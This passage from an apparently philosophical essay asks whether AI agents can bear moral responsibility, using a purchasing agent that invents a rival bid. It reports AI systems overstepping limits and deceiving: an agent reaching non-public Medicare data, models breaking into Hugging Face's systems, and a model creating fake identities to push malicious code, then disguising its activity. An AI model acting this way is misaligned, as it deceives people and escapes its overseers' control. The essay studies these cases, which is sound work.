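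They also give a practical reason for assigning responsibility only to people. In their view, responsibility is a way to motivate people to behave well, so it should fall on those who can make harm less likely. This is a good reason to keep people responsible whatever machines turn out to be. It is a weaker reason to exempt machines, because engineers could test whether telling a machine that it is answerable would change its behaviour.

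### Moral factors

In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) offers terms for describing what artefacts contribute without calling them agents. A moral factor is anything, human or not, that helps determine a morally important outcome or someone's moral behaviour. A police officer, a speed bump and a pothole can all make drivers slow down, so all three are positive factors for road safety. The officer and the speed bump are intentional factors, because someone meant them to have this effect, and the pothole is an accidental one. Oil deliberately spilled on the road is an intentional negative factor.

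Of these, only the officer is an agent. Brey points out that the speed bump's intention is not what makes a car slow down. Planners intended speed bumps to slow cars, so the intention in the explanation is theirs.

Brey's main reason for reserving the word "agent" for people is practical. He thinks a good concept draws attention to what matters without hiding other important things, and calling a speed bump an agent hides the fact that we can argue with a police officer but can only move or rebuild a speed bump. This is less persuasive for a language-model agent, since the supplier could have objected to the purchasing agent's claim and received a different answer. Brey allows that machines able to deliberate about morality and explain their decisions might be "quasi-moral agents", but he denies them full moral agency because they would lack free will and could not feel praise or blame. His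 argument about advanced machines therefore depends on the same disputed powers as the views of Himma and Véliz.

Brey also proposes judging whole arrangements of people and things, an approach he calls structural ethics. For example, whether a camera system in a public square protects privacy depends on the software, the operators and their rules, and who can enter the room where the images are stored. The aim is to redesign the arrangement, whereas criticism of a person usually asks that person to change. An arrangement has no duties of its own, so saying that it ought to be different means that the people who can change it have a reason to do so.

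### Who deceived the supplier?

The purchasing agent resembles the AI in the second Volkswagen story, because the company gave it a goal and it produced dishonest means of reaching it. Its users are the company's managers, and its designers are the developer that trained the model and the engineers who gave it a list of bids and an email account. In Brey's terms, the agent is a negative moral factor for honest dealing, and an accidental one because nobody intended the false claim. A program step that checked every statement about a rival bid against the list would be a positive factor.

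The conduct is not exempt, because we can ask ordinary moral questions about each of these people. The managers asked for the lowest price the agent could get, but did they set any limits on its methods? The engineers could have tested the agent on a supplier who refused to lower its price. The developer may have known that its models make things up under pressure, and may or may not have warned its customers. Depending on the answers, each of them may have been reckless, been careless, or done nothing wrong.

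None of them lied, however. The managers did not know about the message, and the engineers had never heard of this supplier. If the purchasing agent is only a cause, the supplier received a false statement, but nobody intended to deceive it. Its complaint has to change from "you lied to us" to something like "you let a system send us claims that you had not checked". That complaint is still serious, but it describes a different and usually lesser wrong. Defenders of the view should accept this, because their theory explains why a firm that instructs its software to invent bids has done something worse than a firm that fails to check.

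Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, includes more people than the triad does. She treats AI as the outcome of a political process in which developers combine the conflicting wishes of many contributors, such as the people who rate a model's answers during training. Each rater chooses between replies in individual cases, but training turns many such preferences into a general rule that perhaps none of the raters wanted. Dai therefore asks whether the process was legitimate as well as whether the system behaves correctly. She also recommends judging a system by the standards of a particular job. For the purchasing agent, this would mean asking whether it meets the standards of an honest buyer, not whether it is a good person.

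Dai makes her own argument against treating AI as a moral agent, drawing on Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on groups. On their account, a responsible agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. Dai argues that a language model may write that one action is better than another without being able to carry out either. This is true of a model that answers questions about imaginary dilemmas, but the purchasing agent sends emails, and sending the false statement was the harmful act. Dai accepts that a model may control the text it generates, but replies that it could then be responsible only for particular pieces of text, not for wider patterns of harm, and that nobody would have a clear way of holding it to account. The first point still allows the purchasing agent to be blamed for its message, which is a particular piece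 of text.

### The responsibility gap

The main objection to this view is that there may be nobody to hold responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how we assign responsibility for ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how its product behaves in normal use, and this lets the operator control it. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

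Matthias argues that machines that learn while in use undermine this division. One of his examples is a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The operator did not control the system's behaviour.

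Sparrow's *Killer robots* (2007) gives a more disturbing case. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error. Sparrow argues that we cannot fairly blame the programmers if they gave warning of the risk, or if the aircraft was free to make choices they did not predict. He compares them to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. Nor can we fairly blame the commanding officer, who did not choose the target. And Sparrow thinks we cannot hold the aircraft responsible, because punishing it would require it to be able to suffer.

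The argument that both papers suggest has three premises:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that autonomous or learning machines do.
3. The machines cannot be responsible either.

Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harms these machines cause.

Sparrow adds that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He does not conclude that the machines are agents. Johnson also accepts the third premise, so to avoid the gap she has to reject one of the other two.

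### Denying the gap

Johnson's treatment of the learning program suggests that the first premise, as Matthias and Sparrow use it, requires too much control. A man who drives with worn brakes cannot predict whom he will hit, but he is responsible because he knew that he might hit someone. Similarly, to be responsible for this email to this supplier, the company needed to foresee only that a language model told to get the lowest price might say something false. By 2026, anyone buying such a system should know that. Sparrow himself accepts that people who deploy a weapon with a known limitation take on responsibility for it.

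This reply does not cover harms of a kind that no careful person would have expected. But some harms are nobody's fault even when no learning machine is involved. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because of poor visibility and delayed radio signals, and he says nobody is responsible. If the purchasing agent is only a cause, an unforeseeable message from it is also an accident. It seems worse because it looks like something a dishonest person would do.

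*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and claims that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent presupposition. There is certainly a tension in the argument, because the aircraft must be independent enough to relieve the programmers and the officer of responsibility, yet not enough of an agent to bear any itself. Sparrow answers that advanced machines are likely to fall in a grey area between systems whose behaviour is determined and full moral agents. It is hard to see why a machine in that area should relieve people of all their responsibility while taking on none. Matthias's version avoids the problem because it relies only on the makers and operators being unable to predict and control the machine.

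### Assigning duties in advance

Another response is to decide who will be responsible for a machine before anything goes wrong. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to do this for weapons. A company could use its own hierarchy the same way, making one manager responsible for approving the purchasing agent's instructions and another for reading a sample of its emails. If the second manager never reads any, they are at fault, even though they could not have predicted the invented bid.

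Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose, more radically, that someone in a prestigious office agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, even with no other causal connection to it. The prestige of the post would compensate for this risk. The company's head of purchasing might accept such a condition, and the supplier would then know whom to hold to account.

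An agreement of this kind can settle who has to explain, apologise and pay, but it may not settle who is to blame. A man who agrees to take the blame for his brother's crimes may have to accept the punishment, but he has not committed the crimes. According to Matthias, holding someone responsible can mean either expecting them to explain their intentions and beliefs or directing attitudes such as resentment at them. Champagne and Tonkens's proposal works best as a way to ensure that someone must answer, but it leaves open whether resentment towards that person would be fitting.

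Matthias has since put more emphasis on power. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, he said that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. Stating clearly who is responsible will not restrain a company that can ignore its obligations.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), this happened while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, and the company said the agent accessed no personal health records. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a publicly listed email address.

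On 6 October, a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, after the company's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said the company's response had been "not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he admitted that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that the breach itself "should not have happened" and that staff had chosen the contact poorly because they saw the matter as technical.

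Everyone at the hearing treated the company as answerable for what the agent did, as Johnson would recommend. This is not evidence that the agent was merely a cause, because companies also send senior officers to answer for what their employees have done.

There is no responsibility gap for the late warning, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach for weeks and could have reported it. The access itself is harder to assess. Kwon called it accidental and accepted that the company had to answer for it, but he did not say that any particular person was at fault. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could see one here. Johnson would ask what the people who ran the evaluation knew about the risk and what they did to contain it, and the admissions at the hearing do not settle that.

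The proposals that followed assign duties in advance. OpenAI promised to notify affected parties at once, even with incomplete information. It also said it would support mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering. A duty to report applies to the company whether or not anyone was to blame for the breach.

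## The view that different causal powers can still make an agent

Johnson and Verdicchio deny that software acts, because they think it has no intentions. Functionalists would count any state as an intention or a belief if it did the right job. A belief's job, for instance, is to change with the evidence and combine with desires to guide behaviour. Functionalists think agency is multiply realisable, which means it can depend on very different mechanisms, just as one clock keeps time with a pendulum and another with a quartz crystal.

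If this is right, the purchasing agent could be an agent without having a brain or a metabolism. Searle would answer that a program only imitates what a belief does. Functionalists also have to say which functions make something an agent, and whether those functions are enough for it to have duties. Some set conditions that even a robot vacuum cleaner meets, while others require a capacity for moral judgment that perhaps no machine has.

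### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders start from the fact that every description includes some features of a thing and ignores others. A taster describes a wine by its colour and acidity, whereas a restaurant's buyer describes the same bottle by its maker, vintage and price. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, call such a selection of features a level of abstraction. In another paper from the same year, they argued that whether something is an agent also depends on the level at which we describe it. At that level, it must meet three criteria:

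- Interactivity: it and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its own state without this being a direct response to the environment.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

A rock meets none of these three criteria. A pendulum in a sealed case changes its position by itself, but nothing around it affects how it swings. Human beings meet all three. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) contrasts this approach with the standard view, which, like Davidson's theory, requires mental states.

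Floridi and Sanders then define a moral agent as an agent that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, that monitor patients, decide on treatments and learn from the results. H kills a patient and W cures one. Someone who knows only this would say that H did something bad and W something good. We then learn that H is a human being and W is a program. Floridi and Sanders argue that nothing we observed gives us a reason to withdraw the judgment about W.

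They propose a threshold function for judging how well a moral agent behaves. It turns the features we can observe at the chosen level into a number, and the agent is morally good as long as that number stays within an agreed tolerance. For the purchasing agent, the number might be the share of its statements to suppliers that are false, with a tolerance of zero. The invented bid would put the agent over the threshold.

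They separate accountability from responsibility, so they do not conclude that anyone should blame the program. An agent is accountable, in their sense, if it is the source of good or evil. It is responsible only if praise or blame is also appropriate, which may require intentions and understanding. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost child is the source of good, and they are willing to call it a moral agent, although nobody thinks it reflected on its duty. When an accountable program does harm, engineers can modify it, disconnect it from the network or delete it.

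On this view, the purchasing agent did something bad and is accountable for it, even if only people can be responsible. This lets the supplier complain about the message itself, not just about the company's failure to check it.

### Whether the criteria admit too much

The human immune system also seems to meet the criteria. It interacts with microbes, changes without outside prompting and learns from each infection. It sometimes kills people by attacking their organs, but few people would call it a moral agent that has done evil.

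Floridi and Sanders can reply in two ways. The first is that calling something a moral agent commits us to much less than critics assume, since it does not imply blame. But this makes the label less important. Volkswagen's cars exceeded an emissions limit that was also a number with a tolerance, and nobody thinks the cars broke a duty. If the purchasing agent is accountable only in the sense that it caused a harm and engineers can correct it, Johnson could agree with everything except the word "agent".

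Their other reply is that we have to choose a level of abstraction that suits our purpose. If we describe a system in enough detail to see the rules that govern its learning, it no longer counts as adaptable, because those rules never change. This excludes some unwanted cases but creates a problem for the purchasing agent. Its network stays the same while it works, so an engineer can describe it as a fixed rule for turning text into probabilities for the next word. The company's managers see a system that keeps notes, learns which suppliers give way and changes its approach. The system is therefore adaptable at the managers' level but not at the engineer's.

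*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* makes a similar point by distinguishing a user's view of a system from its designer's. Suppose a system acts entirely according to a table it cannot modify. It may look like a moral agent to its user, but its designer can see the table. The paper argues that such a system is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. Another critique, *Levels of abstraction and morality*, concludes that Floridi and Sanders essentially treat moral agents as systems seen through a particular level of abstraction.

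This is a serious difficulty if the question is whether the purchasing agent had a duty. The supplier and an engineer may describe the agent differently, but whether it had a duty not to lie cannot depend on who is describing it. If Floridi and Sanders say that one level is right for moral assessment, they need a reason for choosing it, and a defender of the exemption argument could propose a different level, at which beliefs and intentions are visible.

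In later work, Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence. He thinks engineers have built systems that act successfully without understanding anything, much as a dishwasher gets plates clean without washing them as a person would. This lets him agree with Searle that the purchasing agent does not understand its own email and still hold that it acts. His position is attractive as a description of what AI systems do, but it makes it harder to argue that they have duties. If the agent does not understand what a lie is, it is unclear how it could have been obliged not to tell one.

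### Companies as agents without brains

Companies also lack brains, but people routinely hold them responsible. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, uses this to argue that machines could be responsible too. As in his argument about free will, he relies on what best explains behaviour. He counts some companies, courts and countries as intentional agents because we cannot explain their behaviour well without attributing beliefs and goals to them. A crowd of pedestrians does not qualify, because treating it as an agent explains nothing.

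List concludes that agency can run on at least three kinds of "hardware": biological, electronic and social. He suggests that group agents are a special case of AI that engineers did not have to build, because it runs on people and procedures.

One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible and that the company was sloppy from top to bottom. But nobody was legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Theorists of group agency argue that the company itself should have been held responsible.

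A company or a machine is not responsible merely because someone needs to answer for the harm. List points out that a hurricane may do enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, but that does not make the hurricane responsible. He therefore adds the conditions from his work with Philip Pettit, which Dai also used. The entity must be a moral agent, able to judge whether its options are right or wrong and to respond appropriately to those judgments. It must also know the relevant facts, or have reasonable access to them, and control which option it takes.

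A well-organised company can meet the condition of moral agency through its procedures. An ethics committee might decide that a planned sale would be wrong, and the company might then cancel it. Pettit calls such a company conversable, meaning that outsiders can challenge its conduct with moral reasons and expect reasons in reply.

The purchasing agent clearly meets the knowledge condition, since it could have looked at the list of bids. Whether it had control depends on the arguments about alternatives and difference-making that List developed in his work on free will. Moral agency is the hardest condition to assess. If the supplier had asked whether inventing bids is wrong, the agent would probably have said yes, but List also requires that such a judgment can affect what the agent does. He wrote in 2021 that there was still a big gap between pursuing goals and being a moral agent, but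 he claims that nothing about electronic hardware makes the gap impossible to close.

### What companies get from their members

The obvious objection is that companies are made of people. Fourie traces its best-known version to the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez, who argues that a company's actions always originate in its members. Only the members literally have beliefs and intentions, and we speak of a company as if it had them, much as the law does. On this view, companies don't support the idea that an agent can lack a brain, because they act through members who have brains.

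List and Pettit's work on voting gives a partial answer. Suppose a company's three directors have to decide whether to withdraw the purchasing agent. They agree that they should do so only if three conditions hold: the agent makes false claims, better instructions would not stop it, and the claims harm suppliers. Each director rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so none of them thinks the company should withdraw the agent. But each condition has a two-to-one majority. If the board's rule is to vote on the conditions and accept what follows from them, the company decides to withdraw the agent.

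So "the company decided to withdraw it" cannot simply be shorthand for what most of its directors thought. Velasquez can still say that the decision came from three human votes and a rule that humans adopted. The example shows that a company's judgments can differ from its members' judgments on the same question, but not that a company could make judgments without members who make their own.

That matters for machines, because a company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because its employees can. When a customer complains of unfair treatment, an employee has to understand the complaint. The purchasing agent has no members to do this for it. List accepts that a company's conversability may depend on its members in this way, but replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole can respond to reasons. He thinks this ability, like agency, is multiply realisable, so a machine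 might have it through a different mechanism.

List also observes that machines are in one respect more independent than companies. A company is made up of people, and what it does depends on what they do. People usually only design an AI system and start it, and it may then run with little human involvement. Like Sparrow, he compares designers to the parents of an adult. This independence supports treating the machine's acts as its own, if it acts at all, but it also leaves the machine without the human understanding that a company can draw on.

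Suppose a company replaces its employees with language-model agents, one at a time, until no people are left in it. It keeps its procedures, still answers complaints and sometimes changes its conduct in response. On List's view, it could still be a moral agent. Velasquez would presumably say that it stopped being one, even in the limited sense he allows, when the last person left. The comparison with companies refutes the claim that an agent must have a single brain of its own, but it doesn't establish that an agent could do without human minds, because all the responsible companies that we know of contain people. List can establish that only if functionalism is true of moral judgment as well as of goals.

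### Degrees of agency

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for one condition that separates agents from everything else. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: the system aims for certain states in many different situations and keeps them up when something disturbs them.
- Autonomy: it can start acting without anyone prompting it, and relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in.
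- Efficacy: it affects the world without needing someone else to carry out its suggestions.
- Planning: it takes steps because of what they will make possible later.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons.

Goal-directedness is the only dimension an agent must have, since without it nothing else the system does would have a purpose. A chess program is goal-directed, but a pocket calculator is not, because we gain nothing by supposing that the calculator wants to get its sums right. Dung says that one system is more of an agent than another overall only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. A cat, for example, is more autonomous than the purchasing agent, which does nothing until the company gives it a task. But the purchasing agent may plan further ahead, and in that case neither is more of an agent overall.

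Dung also distinguishes weaker and stronger forms of goal-directedness. A system acts from habit if it has learned that an action works in a certain situation. It has goal-directed control if it also represents the result and chooses the action for that result's value. Psychologists test for this by training rats to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, making the food unpleasant to them. A rat that presses less on its return is responding to the food's changed value, while one that presses as before is acting from habit. Researchers could test the purchasing agent similarly by telling it that the company no longer cares about price and wants a reliable supplier. If it kept inventing rival bids, this would suggest that it was haggling out of habit, not to get a low price.

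Intentionality matters most for duties, and Dung sets a high standard for it. A system needs beliefs that it can combine flexibly and revise in light of evidence. It may also have to represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and accept or reject them. Dung does not require conscious experience, but he leaves open whether anything could have all these abilities without it.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use seven dimensions instead of five. An agent can represent its surroundings and its own options, have goals, and form expectations about how good each option would be. It can choose between the options, plan and monitor a series of actions, learn when results differ from its expectations, and do all this more or less independently. A system can have each capacity to varying degrees.

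Chai and Railton's examples of simple agents include a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner. The larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a suitable place to settle on a reef. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room, checks the floor for dust and switches itself on or off. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is. A grain of sand might follow the same path as the larva, but only because the current carried it.

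This makes it implausible that machines are not agents at all. Fourie describes cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning goals and plans, and the model had far more of both than a sponge larva. Hattiangadi could still say that the model was reproducing patterns from stories about hackers.

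But none of this shows that the model had duties. A sponge larva has none, however well it swims, and improving a vacuum cleaner does not bring it closer to having any. Chai and Railton list the ability to regulate oneself by norms separately from their seven dimensions, as part of more sophisticated agency. Dung leaves moral agency out of his account because he regards acting on moral reasons as a special kind of agency. Some of his dimensions also seem irrelevant to moral agency. A woman with locked-in syndrome who can communicate only by moving her eyes has very little efficacy, but she would still do wrong if she spelled out a malicious lie.

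Dung's account assumes that artificial agents are possible in principle. He defends this assumption as useful, because a theory that ruled out artificial agency could not describe differences between AI systems, but he allows that research might show it to be false. The account is therefore useful for comparing machines, but a defender of the exemption argument would reject this assumption.

According to Facal, Sebo thinks that minimal agency may be enough to describe many living things, but that moral status and responsibility have more to do with the intentional and rational levels of agency. This suggests a more exact version of premise 2, on which having duties requires rational agency, which is the capacity to revise one's beliefs and desires in light of reasons. Someone could then accept that the purchasing agent has minimal agency and still argue that it is exempt.

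### The mouse and the cheese

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, offers a more precise definition. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

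The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

If the mouse chooses to go right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or slip to the left and find it there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Its total chance is 0.70. If it chooses to go left, its chance is 0.30, so it should choose right.

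Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side. The same calculation gives these results:

| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
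| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about each change, will choose right in the first and last cases and left in the other two. A clockwork mouse that always goes right will do equally well in the first case, but it will not adapt when the ice or the cheese changes. To tell the two mice apart, the experimenter has to change how their actions affect the world, because they behave the same way in the original room.

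Further experiments can show what the mouse is trying to achieve. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into algorithms that identify a system's decisions and goals from experiments, and they prove the algorithms correct under certain assumptions. One assumption is that every agent always chooses what gives it the best expected result, which is rarely true of people or language models.

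The definition doesn't refer to neurons, life or consciousness, so researchers could apply it to the purchasing agent. They would first measure how often the agent invents a rival bid when this usually lowers the price. They would then have suppliers raise their prices whenever it mentions a rival, and give it a chance to learn this. If it stopped inventing bids, it had probably been using them to get a lower price. They could also fix the price in advance, so that nothing the supplier believed could change it. If the agent still tried to deceive the supplier, it would seem to be doing so for some other reason, or from habit.

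Whether something is an agent can depend on what we count as part of it. A thermostat does not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies no longer change after training. This is close to Johnson's view that a machine's purposes come from the people who made it.

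A language-model agent is harder to classify. Its network does not change either, but the agent can read that suppliers now punish talk of rival bids and act accordingly. We could call this a new policy, or the same policy responding to a new input. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables a researcher includes in the model. As with Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction, the answer depends partly on how we choose to describe the system.

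### What the causal definition leaves out

Kenton and colleagues wanted to make AI systems easier to analyse for safety and did not offer a theory of duties. The mouse is an agent under their definition but has no duties. A purchasing agent that lies whenever it can get away with it and one that lies only to save a life may both qualify as agents, and the definition gives no basis for judging one better than the other.

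The method can also fail to separate agents whose conduct we want to judge separately. Kenton and colleagues describe a game in which a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, and their algorithm wrongly assigns all the decisions to a single agent. If the purchasing agent and its manager both cared only about the price, the algorithm might similarly attribute the manager's instruction and the invented bid to one agent, even though the supplier may want to know which of them deceived it.

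Honest people create a different difficulty. Suppose a human buyer never invents a bid, whether lying would save her firm a fortune or lose it the contract. If the researchers' model includes only her message and the price, her honesty looks like the clockwork mouse's habit of going right, because she says the same thing however a lie would affect the price. But refusing to lie when lying would be profitable is one of the clearest signs that someone takes a moral norm seriously.

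The definition can accommodate her if the model also includes whether the supplier ends up with a true belief. She would adapt by rewording a phrase in her emails if she learned that the supplier misunderstood it, even if the misunderstanding was helping her firm. The same experiment would distinguish a machine purchasing agent that aimed to keep the supplier properly informed from one that had merely learned to avoid certain phrases, because only the first would correct the misunderstanding.

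## The view that social practice and law decide who answers to norms

Kenton and colleagues' experiments could show what the purchasing agent is trying to achieve, but not whether anyone should hold it to a norm. Behdadi and Munthe (2020) take up that second question in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*. They argue that philosophers should stop asking which powers moral agency requires and ask how far people should include machines in practices that normally presuppose it, such as demanding explanations and assigning responsibility. The purchasing agent's standing would then depend on how people have good reason to treat it.

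### Why the older debate seems confused

Behdadi and Munthe think the two main camps disagree less than they suppose. Johnson says a moral agent needs beliefs and desires that cause its behaviour, while Floridi and Sanders require only interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. But the abilities behind Johnson's condition, such as forming preferences, weighing facts and carrying out a decision, can be understood as tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain inputs. A stock-trading program might have them within its narrow field.

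The two camps still disagree about consciousness. Behdadi and Munthe observe that philosophers mostly require it because they think other things, such as moral competence or being a fit target for praise, depend on it. The requirement is therefore only as strong as arguments like Himma's and Véliz's that these things depend on feeling. Behdadi and Munthe accept that some kinds of moral competence may depend on feeling.

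Writers also use the central terms differently. Some hold that a machine can be a moral agent, and do wrong, without being responsible. Others hold that people could make a machine responsible because this would serve some social purpose, even if the machine is not a moral agent. Still others have introduced "quasi-responsibility" and "virtual" agency. Behdadi and Munthe doubt that all these writers are discussing the same thing.

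Even a clear answer might change little in practice. The philosopher Linda Johansson accepts that a moral agent needs mental states, but says we should treat anything that shows the usual outward signs as if it had them. We already do this with one another, since nobody can observe another person's beliefs. For language models, this argument faces Hattiangadi's objection that the signs may be only reproduced patterns.

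Behdadi and Munthe add an argument from caution, that it is better to treat some things as moral agents when they are not than to exclude real ones. How persuasive this is depends on the practice. The supplier risks little by asking the purchasing agent why it mentioned a rival bid. But if the supplier accepts the agent's apology in place of the company's, it could lose its compensation, which is the outcome Véliz fears. So it makes sense to consider each practice separately. Behdadi and Munthe mention proposals of this kind, on which machines share responsibility with the people they work with, or have roughly the standing of a trained dog. They suggest comparing very advanced machines to a child whose responsibilities grow with age.

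Questions about powers remain under their approach. Before deciding whether to ask the purchasing agent for explanations, the supplier would want to know whether those explanations bear any relation to what produced the message, and whether criticism changes what the agent does next. Behdadi and Munthe accept that the old arguments will be useful here, but for them a power matters only if it makes a difference to how people should treat the machine.

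### Keeping score

The American philosopher Robert Brandom has described what it is to take part in one such practice, the exchange of reasons. For Brandom, to assert something is to undertake a commitment, and to understand an assertion is to keep track of what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to it. He calls this scorekeeping. Fenoglio (2026) applies Brandom's account to language models in *Asymmetric Communication*.

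Suppose a human buyer tells the supplier that a rival has offered the same parts at $9 each. The supplier can now hold her to what follows from that claim, for example that the rival exists and that $9.50 is not the lowest offer she has. He can also ask what entitles her to make the claim. It stands if she forwards the rival's quotation, but if she has nothing to show him, she loses her entitlement to it, and he will trust her less the next time she quotes a price. She keeps track of his claims about his costs and delivery dates in the same way.

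On this view, a commitment is a status that people attribute to one another, not a state inside the speaker. The buyer is committed to the rival's offer even if she was thinking about something else when she mentioned it.

The view that social practice and law decide who answers to norms might seem to favour machines, because it makes their inner workings less important. In *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, AbuMusab argues that the ability to converse is enough to make chatbots social agents. Being a social agent may still fall well short of having duties. Fenoglio, relying on Brandom, reaches the opposite conclusion about chatbots' standing.

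### How a practice can leave machines out

Fenoglio argues that when people and language models communicate, only the people keep score. He gives three conditions:

- Only the human recipient settles whether the model's output is correct or appropriate.
- Only human beings are accountable for what happens when someone acts on it.
- The output has standing in the exchange only if a human being takes it up, even if only to reject it.

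On this account, the purchasing agent's message was false, but the agent made no mistake, because it had committed itself to nothing. The people who deployed it must answer for the claim. Fenoglio treats a model's "hallucinations" the same way. He thinks the word wrongly suggests that the model believed something, when readers expected its output to be true and nothing in the model guaranteed that.

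Fenoglio bases the exemption on standing in a social practice, whereas Searle and Johnson base it on a missing mental state. To have standing, he argues, is to occupy a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and no test of a machine's abilities could show that it occupies one. He therefore sets aside research suggesting that models can sometimes report on their own internal states. He applies the same argument to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. He says people lost control of the models for a time but remained accountable because they had set the goal and the permissions.

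But the purchasing agent does much of what a scorekeeper does. If the supplier says it has no stock and then offers delivery tomorrow, the agent may point out the inconsistency and ask for an explanation. Fenoglio would say this counts as a challenge only because a human takes it as one. Similarly, he says that the shared conventions groups of language models settled on in experiments become norms only when people take them up.

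According to Fenoglio, uptake by a human being confers standing and uptake by a machine does not, because people share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the common activities and reactions that give words their sense, while a model has no stake in the exchange. This is a claim about what machines are like, so the practice alone does not explain the exemption. The claim is close to Barandiaran and Almendros's view that nothing is good or bad for a language model.

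The condition about accountability also doesn't show that the company was the only party committed to its purchasing agent's message, even if the company is liable for it. When a salesman misleads a customer at work, his employer often has to pay, but the salesman was still committed to what he said.

Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a position of their own. He denies only that a machine could acquire one just by becoming more capable. His argument therefore supports exempting machines under present practices, but not exempting every machine anyone could build.

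### Legal duties without rights

Legislators can deliberately create new positions. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that legislators make AI agents "legal actors". The law would attribute an agent's actions to the agent itself and impose duties on it, without giving it any rights. They are mainly concerned with future agents that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer, especially agents working for governments, which might otherwise carry out unlawful orders that a human official would refuse.

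A legal person has both rights and duties, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an entity can have one without the other. Children have many legal protections and fewer duties than adults, and some legal systems protect rivers, which have no duties. If there can be rights without duties, they see no contradiction in duties without rights.

The only precedent they find is slavery, under which the law imposed duties on enslaved people but denied them rights. They mention it for completeness and reject it as a model. It also gives a reason to doubt that AI agents would continue to have duties without rights. They note that the only natural beings that can respond to legal reasons are humans, and that people came to recognise that all of them should have rights. Once AI agents became important to the economy, there might be pressure to give them rights too.

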